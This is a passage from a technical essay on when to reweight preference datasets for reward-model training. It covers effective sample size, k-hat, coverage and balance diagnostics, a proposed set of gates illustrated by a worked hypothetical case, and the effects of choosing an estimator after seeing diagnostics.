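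The main reason is that the policies start out almost identical and drift apart gradually. If the log weights are normal, an ESS of 50% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.83, and about 20% of responses carry half of the total weight. In a batch of 512, that is about 100 responses, enough to estimate the ESS quite well. If the standard deviation were 3, 0.13% of responses would carry half of the weight, and a batch of 512 would often contain none of them. The estimated ESS would then be much too high. In reinforcement learning, the ESS declines through the range where it can still be measured, so the software can act before the policies are too far apart.

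As with particle filters, a false alarm also does little harm, since the remedy is only a smaller step or a fresh batch. A developer with a fixed set of human-written pairs and a synthetic target gets only one value of the ESS, with no earlier values to compare it with, and by then the policies may already be too far apart for the ESS to measure the difference.

### Wrong people or wrong answers?

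Even a reliable measure of overlap would not tell a developer whether reweighting is the right remedy. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, put this question first. They study panels of consumers simulated by language models, which can go wrong because the panel contains the wrong mix of people or because the simulated people answer differently from real ones of the same kind. For features $x$ and average answers $\mu_S(x)$ and $\mu_T(x)$, the total error is

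$$\sum_x \big[p_T(x)-p_S(x)\big]\,\mu_T(x) \;+\; \sum_x p_S(x)\,\big[\mu_T(x)-\mu_S(x)\big]$$

Reweighting can fix the mix if overlap is good, but it can't fix the answers.

The toy dataset shows that the second term can understate the error after reweighting. Suppose target users prefer the longer medical answer 60% of the time instead of 30%. Medical prompts make up only 10% of the source, so the term is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points. After reweighting, they make up half of the total, and the same disagreement causes an error of 15 points. The paper's formal version compares the answers on the shared population that overlap weights produce, where the disagreement would be 6.5 points. A developer who plans to reweight should measure the disagreement on the target mix.

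Tigre and Souto check overlap, compare the simulated answers with human ones within groups, and test whether different language models agree. They use the results to decide whether to trust the simulated panel, correct it or not use it. Bad results can rule a panel out, but good results aren't enough to trust it without human answers to the question being studied. Correcting the panel requires further information, including a full list of the people invited to a human survey and a record of who replied.

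The correction is a doubly robust estimator. In simulations, its bias stayed below 0.03 when at least one of its two models was correct, but coverage of its nominal 95% intervals fell as low as 88%. When people's decision to reply depended on the answers they would have given, the bias was about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the true value.

The researchers also took real surveys with paired human and simulated answers and hid some of the human ones. A preset overlap check withheld the estimate in 99 of 12,000 attempts. The estimates were still badly biased whenever the hidden answers had influenced who replied, which an overlap check cannot detect because it uses only people's features.

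## Which diagnostics should gate a density-ratio correction?

No single check can settle whether to reweight a preference dataset, and no published procedure combines the checks for this purpose, though some come close. Liu and colleagues offer a decision tree in which clinical researchers choose the population of interest, ask whether some cases are impossible, look for overlap in the data, and only then weight the data and check the balance. Landesberg and Narayan list six gates for evaluating language models, where a gate is a check whose result decides whether to apply, alter or refuse a correction. Tigre and Souto sort simulated survey panels into those to trust, correct or abandon. The procedure below combines these ideas, but it is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

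In a hypothetical case, a developer has 5,000 labelled pairs of human-written answers and wants a reward model that can judge answers from a new language model. The developer can generate synthetic pairs cheaply and makes 5,000, but can afford to label only 400 of them, chosen at random. If a reward model picks the preferred answer in half of those 400 pairs, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

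| Gate | What the developer does | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target and labels | Write down the target; have target raters relabel some old pairs | Collect labels from target raters, or refuse |
| Coverage | Look for a human-written counterpart to each synthetic pair | Narrow the target, report bounds, rely on an outcome model and say so, or collect labels |
| Ratio | Check the mean weight and feature balance on held-out data | Refit the ratio; if that fails, rely on an outcome model and say so, or refuse |
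| Raw weights | Compute k-hat, the effective sample size (ESS) and the largest share | Temper, or collect labels where the weights are largest |
| Sensitivity | Repeat the training with other caps and powers | Report the range, or refuse |
| Target test | Compare weighted and unweighted models on labelled target pairs | Keep the unweighted model, or collect more labels |

### Naming the target and relabelling old pairs

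The written target should specify the prompts, the responses, the raters, the quantity of interest and the smallest difference that would change a decision. A vague target can hide a failure. For example, Tigre and Souto tested simulated shoppers by regressing real purchase decisions on simulated ones, where a slope of 1 would be ideal. With the same model and data, the slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93 for the whole sample but only between 0.21 and 0.28 for high-income shoppers.

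In the hypothetical case, the target is pairs of the new model's answers to last month's user prompts, as the developer's current raters would judge them. The developer will use weighted training if it raises accuracy by 3 points.

The current raters then relabel 100 of the human-written pairs, chosen from topics and lengths that are common in the target. They reverse 22 of the old labels, which isn't alarming because two raters from the same pool often disagree too. Reversals mostly in one direction would be more worrying, but 12 favor the longer answer and 10 favor the shorter, a net shift of 2 points with a standard error of 4.7. The case passes, though a sample this small would reliably detect only shifts of about 13 points or more.

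This gate comes early because the weights can look healthy even when the answers are wrong. Tigre and Souto compared real US survey respondents with imitations by the language model Falcon-40B, which had received the same demographic profiles. The ESS was 95% of the sample, yet about 97% of the error came from differences in how the model and the people answered, which reweighting the profiles could not have fixed. On a 100-point scale, the model rated the Democratic Party 18.7 points too low when imitating Democrats and 3 points too high when imitating Republicans.

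Tigre and Souto put overlap first because it is the cheapest check and may rule out a panel before anyone pays for human answers. A developer on a tight budget could reasonably relabel pairs only after checking overlap.

### Why coverage comes before ESS

To check coverage, the developer picks features that raters or the reward model may respond to, such as topic, length, layout and tone. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with domain knowledge, which here means listing the kinds of answer that the human writers could not or would not have produced. Next, the developer measures the distance from each pair, synthetic or human-written, to the tenth-closest other human-written pair. A synthetic pair counts as uncovered if its distance is larger than 99% of the distances for human-written pairs. The choices of tenth-closest and 99% are arbitrary, so someone should read the pairs near the threshold.

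Suppose 22% of the synthetic pairs are uncovered, mostly because they contain answers with headings and nested lists. The ESS would not show this, because it is computed only from existing weights. It was perfect in the earlier example, where 1,000 draws usually missed 90% of the target. Tigre and Souto also warn that near-zero overlap can inflate the ESS, and they add a failsafe that abandons the panel if a classifier separates source from target with an AUC above 0.95.

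Landesberg and Narayan's table of gates includes a minimum for target-typicality coverage. That minimum would have rejected three of the four sets of stabilized weights that passed on ESS. They omit it from their pseudocode for the same gates, so anyone who copied the pseudocode would lose the check that mattered most.

Poor coverage and a low ESS also need different remedies. If coverage is good but the ESS is low, the source has too few examples of the right kind, and tempering or more source data may help. If coverage is poor, neither tempering nor more data from the same writers can help.

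With 22% of the target uncovered, the bounds on a win rate are 22 percentage points wide. The developer could narrow the target to the covered 78%, but would then have to say that the estimate applies only to that part. *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands* (2026) explains that reading an estimate for one weighted population as an estimate for another adds a bias equal to the difference between their true averages. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time in the covered part and 40% in the rest, the overall rate is 55.6%, so reporting the covered rate as the overall rate would overstate it by 4.4 points.

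The developer decides to weight toward the covered part and rely on target labels for the rest. About 88 of the 400 labels will fall in the uncovered part, which is enough to estimate a rate with a standard error of about 5 points.

### Checking the ratio on held-out pairs

A density ratio over whole texts would be useless here, so the developer fits the ratio on the chosen features. This assumes that nothing else about the texts matters. To avoid overfitting, the developer fits the ratio on half of the prompts, computes weights for the other half, and then swaps the halves.

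The mean weight is 0.97 with a standard error of 0.04, which is close enough to 1. A fixed tolerance would make little sense, because the mean varies more when the weights are more uneven. If the mean had been 0.7, the developer would have had to look for a missed region or a fitting error before going further.

Causal inference researchers often treat a feature as balanced if its standardized difference is below 0.1. The harm from a given difference depends on how strongly the feature affects preferences. If half of the target pairs have the feature, 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points. If raters' preferences differ by 30 points between pairs with and without the feature, this imbalance causes a bias of 1.5 points, half the difference the developer cares about.

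Suppose weighting balances topic, length and layout, but a gap of 0.25 remains in how often answers end by offering further help. The developer adds that feature to the ratio and refits. Tempering would be wrong here because it pulls all the features back toward the source. The developer also checks combinations of features, such as long medical answers.

### Checking the raw weights

After the refit, the 5,000 raw weights have a k-hat of 0.45, well below the limit of 0.7. The largest weight is about 65, or 1.3% of the total, and the ESS is 600, or 12% of the pairs.

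An ESS of 12% passes Tigre and Souto's minimum of 10% but fails Landesberg and Narayan's minimum of 30%. Comparing the ESS with the number of target labels already collected is more useful. On the covered part of the target, 600 effective pairs would give a win rate with a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 2.8 points for the 312 target labels there. If the ESS were below about 300, the entire human-written dataset would give a less precise estimate of that win rate than the target labels do. Dutta and colleagues would also want the interval itself.

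The case fails on weight times loss, where k-hat is 0.74. (If the loss $\ell$ can be zero, Vehtari and colleagues multiply the weight by $\sqrt{1+\ell^2}$ instead of $\ell$.) The reward model's largest losses fall on some of the pairs with the largest weights. The developer should read those pairs first, because a few wrong labels could explain the result.

If the labels look right, the next step is to temper the weights. Raising them to the power 0.75 lowers the k-hat of weight times loss to about 0.63 and raises the ESS to about 1,500. The ESS now meets the 30% minimum even though the developer has no more data than before, so the record should also show the untempered figures.

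These numbers are calculated as if the pairs were independent. For correlated draws, Vehtari and colleagues use more of the weights to fit the tail. A dataset with many pairs per prompt needs a similar adjustment, but nobody has worked out what it should be.

### Trying other caps and powers

The developer now trains four reward models with the weights raised to powers of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a fifth with the weights capped at 10. The developer can compare their predictions without labels. If two models pick different winners on 4% of the synthetic pairs, their accuracies across all the synthetic pairs can't differ by more than 4 percentage points.

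Suppose the models with powers of 0.75 and 1 disagree on 4% of pairs, while those with powers of 0.75 and 0 disagree on 12%. The exact power then matters much less than whether to weight at all. If the result had changed sharply between 0.75 and 1, a few heavily weighted pairs would be the cause, and the developer should report the whole range or refuse the correction. Landesberg and Narayan similarly show results for a range of limits on the variance of the weights if their chosen limit takes effect in more than half of the data splits or affects the interval's width.

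The range of powers tested has to include both 0 (no correction) and 1 (the full correction). Ackermann and colleagues tried no power above 0.03 on text, so their results provide little evidence of what the full correction would have done.

Liu and colleagues advise basing the final conclusion on one population chosen beforehand and using the others for sensitivity analyses. The same approach makes sense for powers and caps, so the developer chooses 0.75 before looking at any target labels.

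### Comparing the models on target labels

This last test is still necessary when the weights are good. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) found that every k-hat was below 0.7, so the estimates of predictive accuracy were reliable, but it points out that this did not mean the models predicted well.

Suppose the unweighted model is right on 66% of the 400 labelled target pairs and the weighted model on 69%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points, but because both models judged the same pairs, only the 48 pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. The weighted model is right on 30 of these and the unweighted model on 18. The gain is 3 points with a standard error of 1.7, and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4. A random sample of 400 pairs would reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more.

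More labels would help most on pairs where the models disagree. About 600 of the 5,000 synthetic pairs are of this kind. If the developer labels 200 of them and the weighted model again wins 62.5% of those, the estimated gain is still 3 points, but its standard error is only 0.8 points, smaller than with the first 400 labels.

In the uncovered part of the target, the 88 labels give a standard error of about 5 points on either model's accuracy. The developer could adopt the weighted model and still know little about how well it judges answers with headings and nested lists.

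### Which thresholds carry over to preference data?

| Threshold | Basis | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| k-hat below 0.7, or lower with fewer than about 2,200 weights | Theory, simulations and statistical models, using smoothed weights (Vehtari and colleagues; *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*) | Probably for win rates; untested for training |
| Tail shape $k$: warn above 0.5, refuse above 1 | Whether the variance and mean are finite (Landesberg and Narayan) | The mathematics does, but estimates often fail well before $k$ reaches 1 |
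| Largest share below 1% | A suggested value for the average over many datasets (Chatterjee and Diaconis) | Only as a reason to read the heaviest pairs |
| ESS of at least 30% | At most 3.3 times the variance of equal weights (Landesberg and Narayan) | The arithmetic does, but the cutoff should depend on dataset size |
| ESS above 10%; abandon below 1% | Working defaults (Tigre and Souto) | No evidence |
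| ESS of at least 50% | Token-level ratios in small models (Li and colleagues) | Not to whole responses |
| Target-typicality coverage of at least 0.70 | About 5,000 responses and differences of 0.02 (Landesberg and Narayan) | Not to other dataset sizes |
| AUC above 0.95 means abandon | A failsafe (Tigre and Souto) | No; it can reject a target that the source covers |
| At most 5% of the target outside the labelled range | The largest possible bias for a score between 0 and 1 (Landesberg and Narayan) | Yes for win rates and accuracy, but not for unbounded losses |

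Thresholds carry over best between datasets when they limit error in the units of the final answer. An uncovered share of 5% can change a win rate by at most 5 percentage points in any dataset. In contrast, an ESS of 30% means 30 effective pairs in a dataset of 100 and 30,000 in a dataset of 100,000.

Tigre and Souto acknowledge that their simulations do not validate their thresholds, and they advise developers to fix thresholds in advance and check whether nearby values would change the decision. Their own slope rule shows why this matters, because it has two versions. In the text, they abandon any subgroup with a slope outside 0.5 to 1.5, but in the summary table they abandon it only if the slope has the wrong sign. High-income shoppers, with slopes near 0.25, fail only the first version.

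The k-hat limit has the best evidence behind it, but that evidence concerns estimates of averages rather than training. In training, an unstable gradient may be harmless if the model soon ranks the pair correctly, or very damaging if it arrives early. Someone could calibrate the limit by training many reward models on weighted data with known k-hat values and measuring their accuracy on the target distribution. The experiments described earlier on reweighted preference data did not do this.

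### Do target labels make the other gates redundant?

A sceptic could argue that the developer should skip to the last gate and check only whether the weighted model predicts target labels better than the unweighted one. Strange weights would hardly matter if predictions improved, and a good ESS or k-hat would not justify the correction if they got worse.

This is mostly right for choosing between trained models. A failed k-hat would not be a reason to discard a model that does well on a fresh random sample of the target. But 400 labels are too few to reliably reveal errors in a small part of the target. If 2% of the target consists of medical emergencies, the sample will include about eight of them, and a weighted model that gets most of them wrong could still score higher overall. The labels also don't show why a correction failed, so the developer can't use them to decide whether to refit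 the ratio, temper the weights or hire different raters.

Theory also supports checking overlap before buying labels. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, show that target labels can help very little or improve a classifier dramatically, depending on an exponent that describes how thinly the source covers the regions where the target is concentrated. They also extend a method that requests target labels only where they would help. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) studies how to use unlabelled data to find the cheapest mix of source and target labels for a given accuracy. Both papers assume that source and target agree on the right answers or on the best classifier, so relabelling some old pairs is still necessary. Neither paper's exponent can be calculated from an ESS or a k-hat, so the theory doesn't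 supply a threshold.

The sceptic's case against the diagnostics is weaker when the goal is to estimate a win rate. A weighted estimate is only as trustworthy as its standard error, and the developer needs the diagnostics to judge whether that standard error is reliable. The exception is when the target labels alone give a precise enough estimate, because the developer then doesn't need weights.

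### Does choosing a method after seeing the diagnostics distort the result?

A developer who acts on checks that use labels could steer the correction toward a preferred answer. Coverage, balance, the ESS and the k-hat of the weights don't carry this risk because they use only the texts.

Suppose, for simplicity, that coverage is complete and the developer wants to know how often raters prefer the longer synthetic answer. The 400 target labels give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2.5 points. The weighted human-written pairs, with an ESS of 600, give an estimate with a standard error of 2.04 points and an unknown bias. If the two estimates differ significantly at the 5% level, the developer reports the target estimate. Otherwise, the developer reports the weighted estimate and its 95% interval.

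| Bias of the weighted estimate | How often the reported 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 94% |
| 3 points | 77% |
| 5 points | 60% |
| 10 points | 84% |
| 15 points | 95% |

The interval's coverage is close to the nominal 95% when the bias is zero or so large that the test nearly always detects it. In between, the test often misses a bias large enough to pull coverage well below 95%. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated experiments with 400 units, where intervals lost coverage when a test chose the estimator and regained it as the bias grew.

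Statisticians have proposed repairs. *Introducing the b-value* (2026) analyzes an estimator that moves the unbiased estimate toward the biased one, but only up to a limit. With these numbers and a 5% test, it would move the estimate 60% of the way, and never by more than 3.8 points. The resulting bias can't exceed that limit, so an interval can allow for the worst case. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) constructs intervals that remain valid after a test, but warns that they may be hardly narrower than intervals from the unbiased sample alone, even when the estimate is much more accurate. The paper also covers only a single test. The procedure here has several gates that use labels, and combining them is an unsolved problem.

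Often the developer can avoid the choice. The weighted reward model can predict the outcome for all 5,000 synthetic pairs, and the 400 target labels can then correct its average error. If the ratio was poor, the predictions will be worse and the interval wider, but the estimate will still be centered on the truth, provided that the reward model did not train on those 400 labels. Reducing the residual variance from 0.25 to 0.20 would lower the standard error from 2.5 points to about 2.2. That is a small gain from 5,000 old labels, but this method doesn't require the ratio to pass a test.

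Developers should also report the corrections that a diagnostic blocks, because reporting only those that pass makes the procedure look more reliable than it is. Tigre and Souto counted each estimate that their overlap check withheld as a failure to cover the true value.
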